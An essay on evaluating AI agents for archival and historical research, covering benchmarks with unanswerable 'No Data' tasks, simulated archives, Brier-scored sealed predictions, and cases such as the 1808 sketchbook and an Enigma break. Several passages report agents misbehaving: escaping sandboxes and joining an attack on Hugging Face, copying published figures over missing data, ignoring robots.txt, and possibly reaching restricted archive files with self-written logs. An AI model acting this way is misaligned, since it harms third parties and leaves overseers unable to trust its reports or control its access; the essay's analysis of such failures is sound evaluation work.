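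Giving an agent a subscription might not remove its bias toward open-access papers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references without letting them search. Of the references that were real, 77% to 92% were open access, depending on the model. The models may have seen more open papers in training, or they may tend to cite famous papers, which might be free more often. If training is the cause, an agent with a subscription may still search for the open papers it saw then.

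### When the right answer is "No Data"

Evaluators can test whether an agent notices missing evidence by asking it a question whose data are unavailable, which requires no subscription or archive visit. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) includes ten such questions in a benchmark of 221 tasks built from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication.

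For each paper, the agent received the original researchers' posted data and code, but no web access. Alizadeh and colleagues removed names, titles and results files so that the agent could not easily recognise the study or copy its findings. The agent had to get the code running and then answer questions about the output, such as the size of an effect or which measure scored highest on a graph. Alizadeh and colleagues had already run the code three times and, except in the ten tasks with missing data, kept only results that matched the published ones every time. This made it unlikely that a wrong answer was the fault of the original code.

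One of the papers measured cheating in online surveys in Germany and the United States, but only the German data had been posted. The correct answer for the share of respondents who cheated on at least one item was 0.236 for Germany and "No Data" for the United States.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, did each task three times. Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the published paper included, and again with an instruction to try other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the paper's.

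| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, "No Data" tasks | Codex, "No Data" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, the paper and the instruction to match it | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

With only the data and code, Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers and Codex for 35.8%. Much of the gap came from how well they repaired old code. Claude Code always got an answer, but Codex gave none for 17.8% of the tasks because it could not get the code to work, even with extra guidance from Alizadeh and colleagues. The agents also had to infer each study's research questions from its code and data, and did about equally well, matching 73.5% and 70.0% of them.

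The agents' memory of the papers probably explains little of this. Both agents did about as well on papers published after their training data ended as on earlier ones, and Claude Code could fully identify only 11.1% of the papers. But recognizing a paper may affect scores on other tests. On 54 social science tasks from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, both agents scored 100% when the files included the papers' titles and authors. Without these details, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Removing the details may also have broken some of the code, since Codex's failure rate rose from zero to 16.7%.

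The "No Data" tasks gave the most useful result for archival research. Without the paper, both agents always recognised that the data were missing. With it, Claude Code answered wrongly in 11 of 30 attempts and Codex in three. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the agents tended to copy the published number. Claude Code's overall score still rose, because the paper raised its score on the other 211 tasks from about 93% to 96%. A benchmark with only a few unanswerable questions should therefore report the results on them separately.

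Only Codex clearly got worse at reporting missing data when it was told to match the paper, falling from 27 correct attempts to 18. Claude Code's score rose slightly, from 63.3% when it had the paper but not the instruction to 70.0% when it had both, a difference of two attempts out of 30. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the instruction made both agents worse, but for Claude Code they compare the 70.0% with its 100% before it had the paper.

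Historians face a similar problem when a book quotes a figure from a ledger that has since disappeared. An agent can reasonably report the figure from the book, but it must not imply that it read the ledger.

The perfect scores without the paper also warrant some caution. The example questions included an instruction to answer "No Data" if the data were missing, and an agent could search the whole folder. A historian gets no such hint, and the missing evidence may be in a box that nobody has thought to open. An agent that always answered "No Data" would also get all ten tasks right, so evaluators need to count how often agents give that answer when the data are there.

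### Licensed access

The most direct way to include paywalled papers is to give the agent a library login. In *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, Jaradeh and Auer propose connecting agents to the systems universities use to give their members access to journals. They also propose that the agent alert the user when it cannot open a paper, and that benchmarks score its "coverage under paywalls".

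An evaluator could run each question with and without a login to the paywalled sources. Suppose experts list 20 relevant paywalled papers, and the agent reads three without the login and 12 with it. Lack of access explains nine of the 17 papers it missed without the login. It missed the other eight because it searched badly or misjudged what was relevant. Morrone and colleagues suggest that a tool might write a different review inside a university than outside one, and this comparison would test that.

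An evaluator who gives an agent a login to paywalled sources has to pay for the subscriptions and spend time negotiating with publishers, because a licence for human readers may not allow automated reading or let the evaluator send articles to a model provider. Another laboratory would need the same subscriptions to repeat the test. A login also doesn't give the agent access to documents that exist only on paper.

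### A simulated archive

For paper documents, an evaluator could scan a whole collection, hide the scans and show the agent only the catalogue. When the agent requests an item, the software charges a fee, advances a simulated clock and releases the images. The fees and waits could match real ones, such as the wait of up to 30 business days for a scan from the National Archives of Australia. An agent with 90 simulated days would then have to decide which requests to send together and which to hold until it had read other documents.

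Every agent would use the same archive, so the test would be repeatable. The evaluator could also include obstacles such as a lost volume, a closed file or a box with a misleading label.

Researchers have tried parts of this design. SUSHI hid most of a digitised collection and *TreasuryQA Bench* used a simulated drive, but neither made an agent request documents and wait for them. A test that combines a hidden collection with requests, fees and delays is still a proposal.

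Most of the cost comes at the start, when the evaluator has to scan irrelevant boxes as well as relevant ones because an agent might ask for any of them. Copying 100,000 pages at The National Archives' price of £1.04 per page would cost £104,000, although a bulk order would presumably be cheaper. Borrowing unpublished scans from a digitisation project would avoid most of this cost.

### A person who fetches documents

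An evaluator could let the agent use a real catalogue and send a person to photograph whatever the agent requests, instead of scanning everything. In *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?*, Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) similarly argue that agents should recognise when a source is inaccessible, look for another route, and work with people to get data that are not on the web. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea.

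In an invented example, a catalogue lists 400 boxes of an estate's papers, and the agent must find out what masons earned per day while building the estate's stables in 1721–23. The agent may request ten boxes. Two historians have searched the collection and found three relevant boxes. One contains the estate's building accounts, another its contract with a master mason, and the third the mason's own day books, which ended up among a lawyer's papers. The day book for 1722 is lost. The evaluator awards two points for each of the three boxes, two for the correct wage and two for reporting the missing volume.

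The first agent requests the building accounts, which show a rate of 32 pence a day. It notices that all the money went to one man, so it requests the contract and learns that he supplied the workers. Its next three requests produce only letters, but one letter names his lawyer. The sixth box contains the day books, which show that the workers received 24 pence. The agent reports 24 pence for 1721 and 1723, says that the 1722 volume is missing, and scores ten out of ten.

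The second agent spends all ten requests on the estate's own accounts. It copies the rate of 32 pence correctly but reports it as the masons' wage, and scores two. If the evaluator had put the three important boxes in a folder, the second agent might have opened the day books and done as well as the first.

This method mainly takes up the fetcher's time. If each box takes half a day, the first agent's requests take three days and the second's take five. Ten agents with three attempts each could request up to 300 boxes, which would take 150 days. The fetcher can reuse the photographs when two agents request the same box, so the photographs would gradually form a simulated archive of the boxes that agents request.

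The fetcher also has to avoid giving hints, although a real archivist would often suggest a better box. The requester's identity could also affect the response, so every agent's requests should go out under the same name and affiliation. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) describes an experiment with emailed requests for papers and data, and reports bias based on the requester's race and institution.

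### Sealed prediction

In the cheapest design, the agent never sees the document. The evaluator picks an unopened document and writes statements about what it might contain. The agent gives the probability that each statement is true, and the evaluator records these forecasts before anybody opens the document. Two people then read the document and decide which statements are true.

The Brier rule scores the forecasts by the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

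Brier score = [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*pₙ* − *oₙ*)²] / *n*

Here *p* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and *n* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the document is another London mason's day book, and the agent has seen only its catalogue entry. These forecasts and outcomes are invented:

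| Statement | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book names individual workers | 0.9 | True | 0.01 |
| Most masons earned less than 30 pence a day | 0.8 | True | 0.04 |
| At least one week lists days but no pay | 0.7 | True | 0.09 |
| A woman appears among the paid workers | 0.2 | False | 0.04 |
| Most of the men worked more than 250 days a year | 0.6 | False | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, so the score is 0.54/5 = 0.108, much better than 0.25. If the agent had given the last statement a probability of 0.99, its squared gap would have been 0.98 and the overall score 0.232, barely better than guessing.

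The rule also rewards honest probabilities. If an agent believes a statement is true with probability *q* but reports *p*, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. An agent that is 70% sure expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

This design would expose an agent that trusts published figures too much. Before Stephenson's work on Kempster's books, an agent that knew the published literature might have been confident that Kempster's men earned the wages in Gilboy's tables, but the books would have shown that they did not.

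However, five forecasts are far too few to rank agents. An agent that always forecasts 70% and is right 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.21. Over five forecasts, chance alone would typically move its average by about 0.08, which is twice its lead over guessing. Reliably distinguishing this agent from guessing would take more than 80 independent forecasts, and statements about a single book are not independent.

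The evaluator has to write the statements, because an agent that chose its own could predict only obvious things. A historian should also make forecasts from the same catalogue entry, to show how much is predictable. One visit to the archive is enough to test every agent, and the evaluator can reuse the document for later models as long as its contents stay private. But the score measures only what an agent expects and how well it judges its own uncertainty, not whether it could find or read the document.

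FABench and other forecasting tests already score predictions about the news by the squared gap between prediction and outcome. Sealed prediction for archival documents is best treated as a proposal.

### Why permission has to count

A score that counts only the documents an agent finds will reward an agent that breaks into restricted sources. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that during an internal OpenAI security test in July 2026, agents escaped from their isolated environments onto the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

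Smaller breaches are easier to overlook. Some news publishers use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs not to read their pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* reports that several of the older tools it tested seemed to ignore such requests. In an archive, a breach could harm the people named in the records. The Dutch collaboration files, for example, are still not freely online because of privacy concerns.

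An agent that breaches an access restriction should fail the whole attempt, however good its answer is, because it may still gain from the breach if it loses only a few points. If the mason's day books had been in a closed file, opening it would have earned the agent two points for the box and two for the wage, so a three-point penalty would have left it with a net gain of one point. The evaluator also needs a log of every request, since the answer alone may not show how the agent got the document.

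The rules have to be specific. An agent may use a free copy that an author has legally posted, but it may not use someone else's password.

An agent can avoid breaking any rules by never requesting difficult material, so the test also needs files that are closed at first but available on application. The agent should earn points for applying for these files and waiting for an answer. A simulated archive of invented personal files would be the safest place to test this, because an agent that opened a closed file would not expose a real person's records.

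## What do AI solutions to open historical problems show?

Building a simulated archive takes a lot of work. It is easier to test an agent on a problem that historians have not solved. The agent can't have memorised the answer or looked it up, just as it couldn't with an unpublished ledger. But there is no answer key, and somebody may have to find new evidence before anyone can mark the answer. In the autumn of 2026, several people tried this with the newest models, and some of the answers turned out to be right.

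### The sketchbook of 1808

In 1808 an unknown artist travelled from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and drew the sights along the way. Yale University's Beinecke Library bought the sketchbook from a bookseller in 2020. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolours. Most of the pictures have short captions in a distinctive hand, but only three have dates.

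Mark Humphries, the historian who tested Gemini on handwriting, found the sketchbook in Yale's catalogue in 2022 and spent many hours trying to identify the artist. He gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra before its release because he thought it was impossible to solve (Humphries, 2026, *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*). The model named an artist in 22 minutes, with little prompting and using only public sources.

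Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes the main steps. Thousands of people travelled that route in the early 19th century, and the model narrowed the field using the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader. On 6 June 1808, Frobisher noted that the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army, had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. That fits the sketchbook, which has a drawing of the Chaudière Falls, in present-day Ottawa, dated 8 June.

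The model then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by Juliette Reboul that mentions a diary Chabot kept on his journey. It could not read the diary, which was on microfilm, but it predicted that the diary would confirm its answer. Humphries ordered copies. The handwriting resembled that of the captions, and the dates and places matched. On 18 June, Chabot wrote that he had reached Fort St Joseph and "made a sketch", and described the view of the fort shown in the sketchbook.

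The entry for 18 June is much stronger evidence than the early dates and places or the handwriting. McGillivray and McKay set out with Chabot, so the early dates and places would fit them too. The handwriting could distinguish the three men, but Humphries compared it himself, knowing which answer to expect, and says he is not a handwriting expert, according to GeekWeek's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026).

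The prediction about the diary is more impressive than the name because the diary could have shown that Chabot was somewhere else in June. A name that fits the known facts may only be the best of several poor candidates. The prediction was in effect sealed, but a single forecast without a probability is not enough to score.

Humphries also tried Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which named Chabot in about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. A test that graded only the name would have scored Fable and Astra equally, even though only Astra gave Humphries a way to check the name.

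Fur-trade historians had little reason to read Reboul's thesis, which is about refugees from the French Revolution, as Humphries told TechCrunch in an interview that appears in Ammon News' *OpenAI's latest model cracked a historical mystery*. Someone who had Chabot's name might also have found the diary through a Library of Congress finding aid, which lists his papers among those of the Lafayette family under his later title, comte de Jarnac. The difficult step was connecting a Canadian sketchbook with a French family's papers.

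### The museum's answer

Humphries had written that a human would be unlikely to replicate what the model did. After he published his post, he heard from Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park. *The Implications of Fast History* (Humphries, 2026) reports that Zettek and his colleague Shawn Patterson had identified Chabot two years earlier, and that Zettek had later found the diary as well. They were working on an in-person exhibition and had not put their findings online.

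Humphries had unknowingly helped to start their search. In January 2023 he sent Parks Canada a copy of the Fort St Joseph drawing, and a historian at the fort passed it on. Humphries says the two researchers then worked much as Astra did.

Zettek and Patterson's work disproves Humphries's claim about what humans could do, but it makes the case a better test of the model because it provides a private answer to check the model's against. They reached their answer without seeing the model's, and the model had no obvious way to see theirs. Humphries might have been too ready to see a match in the handwriting, but that can't explain why two other people had already chosen the same man from the many who made the journey.

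If both investigations relied on the same diaries, their agreement checks the reasoning but adds no new evidence about the artist. Somebody who knew of the museum's work could also have mentioned Chabot's name online, though there is no sign of this. Yale had not acted on the finding by late November, according to 凤凰网's *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026), a Chinese report on Humphries's interview with Business Insider.

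It is also unclear how much faster the model was, because nobody has published a comparison of the hours spent on the whole job. Zettek worked on the question over several years, but presumably not full time. The model's 22 minutes don't include the time Humphries took to order the diary and compare it with the sketchbook, or the roughly three more working days he spent writing up the discovery. The model was surely much faster at the search itself.

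### An Enigma message and two unexplained file numbers

In September 2026 an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, solved a problem whose answer was much easier to check. In the Second World War, the German army enciphered its radio messages with the Enigma machine, which scrambled letters using rotating wheels and a plugboard. Frode Weierud's website, Crypto Cellar Research, publishes messages that nobody has been able to read.

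In *The MVUEH Break*, Weierud (2026) says that Carter Leffer asked the model only to see whether it could break any of the messages. The model chose an 82-letter message that an SS quartermaster's radio station had received on 10 July 1941. Every attempt to break it since 2005 had failed.

The model guessed that the text contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row, because the text seemed related to the next message in the station's log, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017. Codebreakers call such a guess a crib. The model then wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the Bombe, the wartime device that searched for settings consistent with a crib. It found the key after two days.

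The two messages were almost identical, but their keys were completely different. The published copy of the unbroken message also contained several transcription errors, and the machine's left-hand wheel had turned near the end, which rarely happens and makes a message harder to break. Weierud saw immediately that the solution was right. A wrong key produces gibberish, so a key that turns a whole message into sensible German is very unlikely to be wrong.

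According to the model's logs, it had looked for an image of the original message, presumably to check the transcription, and had named two files of radio messages in the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive. The file numbers were correct. Weierud had spent several weeks researching those files, and his website mentioned the discovery of new message collections but did not give the numbers. He could not tell whether the model had got into the archive's digitised collections or found the numbers elsewhere. He also could not identify a "private collection" that the model mentioned.

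There may be an innocent explanation. According to the log, the model inspected catalogue records but did not manage to see the relevant scans. If so, it probably found the numbers in a catalogue and never opened the files. But the model wrote that log entry itself, so an evaluator would need an independent record of the pages it visited to confirm this.

Anyone can test the Enigma key, so the gap doesn't cast doubt on that solution. Most historical answers can't be tested this way. If Astra had quoted Chabot's diary without saying where to find it, Humphries could not have ruled out that the quotation was invented.

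Provenance therefore needs a separate score. The evaluator could check whether each document an agent cites exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the agent read the document itself or only a description of it. The Enigma run would then get full marks for the message but lose some for the two files. In the sketchbook case, Astra would deserve credit for pointing to a footnote that Humphries could look up and for presenting the diary's contents as a prediction.

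### Which problems suit an agent?

In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) proposes five conditions for problems that current models can solve. Experts should already have identified the problem, and the data should be fully digitised and accessible. The work should draw on the models' strengths, such as reading many languages, advanced mathematics or searching across fields, and writing custom software should help. Above all, it should be possible to prove or disprove a solution clearly.

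Breen thinks three kinds of work meet these conditions: breaking codes, tracing texts through translations and adaptations, and connecting findings from separate specialisms. The sketchbook belongs to the third kind but fails one of his conditions, because the decisive document was not online. His conditions may be too strict. An agent can sometimes solve a problem that depends on undigitised evidence if something online points to the evidence and a person can fetch it.

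Breen also tried some problems himself, and GPT-6 Astra identified a French alchemical text as the source of a passage that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin. A specialist could check this by comparing the two texts. It is harder to show that the discovery is new, and Breen says only that nobody seems to have made it before. His caution is reasonable, because Humphries also believed that the sketchbook problem was unsolved.

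His other trial used *Liber Loagaeth*, a book that the Elizabethan scholar John Dee thought contained angelic revelations. Dee's assistant, Edward Kelley, supplied the text. The model concluded that the book is not in code and consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables. It also compared the repetition in the text with Dee's diary and concluded that Kelley became lazier after a particular date.

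Breen finds the verdict plausible because he considers Kelley a charlatan. But the problem doesn't meet his own most important condition, because failing to find a readable message can't prove that the book wasn't in code, although finding one would prove that it was. Laziness is also only one possible reason for more repetition. The verdict is a reasonable hypothesis, but the problem should not count as solved.

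Breen also argues that the key to the Enigma break was noticing all the available information, and he quotes Weierud's note about the Bundesarchiv. His general point is fair, since the model noticed the connection between two messages. But the model took its crib from a message that Shovkoplyas had already broken, and the Bundesarchiv files seem to have played no part.

### Successes without a success rate

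These cases prove that agents can solve some open historical problems, but not how often they succeed, because nobody knows how many problems people have given them. Suppose an agent can solve 5% of such problems, and 100 enthusiasts each give it a different one. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If only the successful users write about their results, readers will see about five solutions and none of the failures.

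Humphries told TechCrunch that he had asked Astra about other fur-trade sources, and in some cases it gave only "qualified guesses" about the author. Those answers may have been sensible, but nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many sources he tried.

The Enigma successes can be compared with a clearer total. Crypto Cellar Research reports that people have broken almost all of the 1941 messages, so the remaining ones are presumably among the hardest. Kurfürst's *Kryptologové jsou v šoku. AI vyřešila zprávy z druhé světové války* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke a second message, unbroken since 2005, within the same week, which makes a single lucky run less likely. But GPT-6 Astra chose its own target because it looked promising, so its success is weak evidence about the 12 messages that Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma* (2026) counted as still unbroken on 23 September.

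The people who chose these problems also had reasons to want the AI to succeed. Breen wants AI companies to fund historical research, and Humphries writes regularly about what AI can do for historians. Both are also critical of AI at times. Humphries told Business Insider that he was more ambivalent about AI than people assume and does not use it to write. Still, someone who uses these models every day will tend to choose problems that suit the models, even without meaning to.

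### Is this what historians do?

Some historians told Humphries that the sketchbook was not representative of their work. He replies that a public historian had tried to solve the same problem as part of his job, so it must be typical of at least one kind of historical work.

That is a good answer to the objection that the problem was artificial, but it doesn't show how much of a historian's work is like this. Identifying an artist means finding one name, and a single document can settle it. Chabot's diary is about 162 pages long and describes life in Canada and the fur trade. Deciding what the diary changes about the history of that trade is a different task, and nobody has reported giving the model that task. Humphries told TechCrunch that he did not think models were ready for high-level interpretation, partly because the readers of history are human.

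Others objected that people could have done the same work. Humphries agrees, and Zettek and Patterson have shown that people could. But a historian would have to check each of the hundreds of people mentioned in the sources, and Humphries doubts that many historians would spend years on a minor sketchbook. If he is right, agents could still be valuable for answering questions too small to justify a historian's time.

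Humphries compares the critics to mathematicians who dismissed AI's first solutions to the Erdős problems, a large collection of mathematical questions, because professionals did not usually work on those problems. AI later solved much harder ones. He accepts that AI may not progress the same way in history. Breen's last condition is a reason to expect slower progress, because nothing like a formal proof can settle an interpretation of the past.

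### Turning open problems into a fair test

An evaluator could use the same kinds of problem to measure a success rate, but would have to complete the list of problems before any agent saw it. Archives, museums and editors could submit questions from their own work. The evaluator could then draw a random sample from each type, so that codes and missing names did not dominate the test.

*GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved a set of German radio messages from the First World War that appears on a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers. The list would become a fairer test if somebody ran the same agent on all 50 and published every result, though it would still measure only codebreaking.

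Problems that someone has solved but not published would be especially useful, because their answers are already known. Zettek and Patterson's identification of Chabot was unpublished until Humphries wrote about it. A museum could give its answer to the evaluator in a sealed file and publish it after the test.

Every agent should get the same number of attempts and the same time limit, and every attempt should count, even those that end without an answer. The evaluator would also need a budget for copies of documents, since the sketchbook case would have ended with only a plausible name if nobody had ordered the diary.

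Some answers will remain uncertain even after further research. Suppose an agent answers 30 of 60 questions, and researchers later confirm 12 answers, refute eight and can't settle the other ten. The agent has answered between 12 and 22 of the 60 questions correctly, or 20–37%. It was right on 12 of the 20 answers that researchers could settle, or 60%. Reporting only the 12 successes would hide both the wrong answers and the uncertain ones.

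The people who check the findings should not know the agent's answer. For the sketchbook, the evaluator could give a handwriting expert the captions and samples from six travellers, including Chabot, and ask which sample matches, if any. An expert who picked a sample at random would choose Chabot's one time in six, and two experts doing so independently would both choose his one time in 36. The samples should include McGillivray's and McKay's handwriting, because the journey's early dates can't rule them out.

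This method works well for names, dates and codes. Broader questions would need expert grading, ideally in blind comparisons with historians' answers. The evaluator should also keep confirmed solutions private until every agent has finished.

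## Do scores on these tests predict how well AI can automate science?

An agent that solved a third of a list of open historical problems would clearly be useful to historians. Whether we should also expect it to do much of the work in biology or physics depends on the test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores forecast performance on something else that matters. A university entrance exam, for example, has predictive validity if students with higher marks go on to get better degrees.

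An evaluator first has to decide what the scores should predict, such as the share of real research tasks an agent completes unaided, how much faster researchers work with its help, or whether its findings hold up. The last takes longest to measure, but it can change how successful the agent appears. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

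Archival benchmarks mostly report accuracy, cost and reasons for failure. Testing whether their scores are predictive also requires data on how the same agents performed in actual research. Without those data, any argument that the scores are predictive has to rely on what the benchmark tasks have in common with research and on evidence from other benchmarks.

### What archives and science have in common

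Much empirical science relies on records made for other purposes. Climate scientists take old weather readings from ships' logs, and epidemiologists work out past death rates from parish registers. Both need to know which records survive, who wrote them, and whether two sets of figures come from the same source. An agent that treated four copies of Gilboy's wage figures as independent confirmations might also count one clinical trial four times in a medical review.

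Scientists also use AI a great deal for reading. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Over half of the average scientist's messages were for reading or writing. But the scientists worked in fields such as biology and physics, so they were probably asking mostly about modern papers, which are much easier to read than a mason's day book.

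*Towards AI Economic History* argues that economic history is even better suited to automation than the natural sciences, because it requires no experiments. It describes hypothetical agents that collect scans from digital archives, turn them into datasets, link those to public data and analyse the result. Tests such as *TreasuryQA Bench* cover much of that sequence, so their scores could plausibly predict how well an agent does quantitative economic history.

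The same argument is a reason to doubt that the scores predict much about chemistry. If economic history is easy to automate because it needs no laboratory, success there doesn't show that an agent could do laboratory work. The post also leaves two jobs to people: asking original questions and finding the paper sources still scattered across archives. Most archival benchmarks don't test either of these.

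A habit of checking might carry over more widely. An agent that checks a faint digit against the column's total is guarding against a small error that would spoil everything after it, like the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts. But a printed total gives an agent an obvious way to check, whereas a long proof gives no hint of where the mistake is, so an agent could be good at checking tables and bad at checking proofs.

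### Where the comparison breaks down

Misread digits were the most common cause of failure on the scanned Treasury accounts. A chemist may never have to read a blurred digit, because many laboratory instruments save their readings straight to a file. Better page-reading software could therefore raise an agent's archival score considerably without making it any better at designing experiments.

Mathematics is the clearest evidence that AI can do research without being good at archival work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI has already solved open problems in mathematics, while drug discovery and experimental biology have not sped up nearly as much. Proofs don't require archival records, so archival skill isn't a requirement for all research, though it could still matter in fields that depend on records.

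Another likely reason for progress in mathematics is that programs can check the answers, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct ones. The same is true of programming, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the measures on which models had started to improve faster were concentrated in these two fields. Developers could train agents the same way on questions about old accounts, as long as a program can compute the answer key. Archival scores might then rise quickly without agents getting better at judging conflicting sources, which would make the scores a worse guide to wider ability.

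Experimental science also has bottlenecks that better reading can't remove. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. For 41%, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

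Checking the AI's work uses up part of this gain. For 46% of the respondents who save time, it takes more than a quarter of the hours they gain. Someone in that group who saves seven hours spends more than an hour and 45 minutes checking.

A simple calculation shows how much a bottleneck matters. If AI speeds up a share *s* of a project by a factor of *k* and leaves the rest alone, the whole project goes faster by

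speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a biologist spends half their time on reading and analysis and the other half on experiments. An agent that makes the reading and analysis ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.82. One that makes them a hundred times faster speeds it up by a factor of 1.98. An archival test might show a large difference between the two agents, but the biologist would barely notice it.

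The survey can't show how large this effect is in practice, because it recorded what scientists believe about their own work. Hall notes that it recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Gamble (2026) adds in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the scientists were all in the United States or the United Kingdom. "Data collection" is also ambiguous. It could mean growing cells, which an agent that is good with archives can't do, or finding data in a hospital's old admission books, which the agent could help with.

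### How well do other benchmarks predict real work?

Evidence from AI research gives some idea of how far benchmark scores can differ from performance at work. The best-known measure of progress in that field is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's original tasks doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

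The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed it in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

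A tenfold increase in task length can be much harder for AI systems at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

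A model's time horizon in one field also does not reliably carry over to another. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. Working with old documents also requires vision, so a model's record in programming may be a poor guide to how well it will handle a faded register, and vice versa.

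METR has compared tidy and messy work since it introduced time horizons in 2025. It rated the messiness of its longer tasks on 16 features, such as whether resources were limited, whether the environment changed during the task, and whether a program could score the result. The models of the time did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. These features describe the conditions of the work, so a task with a badly blurred ledger and one correct total would count as fairly clean. A benchmark full of poor scans may therefore not test the messiness that makes research hard.

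The November update includes tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. Models are still weaker at judgement than at coding, and archival benchmarks tend not to test judgement.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He converts models' scores on a general index into time horizons at an 80% success rate, then compares these with the horizons on tasks that the companies' staff had given to agents. The benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available in September, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal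 figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

The size of the gap depends on how well that conversion works, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff hand over may be impossible. A benchmark could also be far too optimistic and still rank models correctly. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the benchmark for forecasting.

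Models that rank highly can also fall short of what an employer needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index.

### What OpenAI's agents complete

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are close to the first of the outcomes that an archival score might forecast. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help:

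| Tasks | Period (2026) | Completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 1 August–18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August–18 October | 25% |

Better models may not explain all of the rise in coding agents' estimated success rate since March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers had learned to hand over only suitable tasks, the rate would have risen even with the same models.

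The difference between types of task is more informative. Over the same 11 weeks, agents at one company completed 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another. An archival benchmark gives each agent a single score, which can't account for this gap of 54 percentage points. Both kinds of task are part of building AI models, and neither involves a laboratory or an archive.

Research also involves more than completing tasks. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers, in interviews, criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited these to people, though they said its coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

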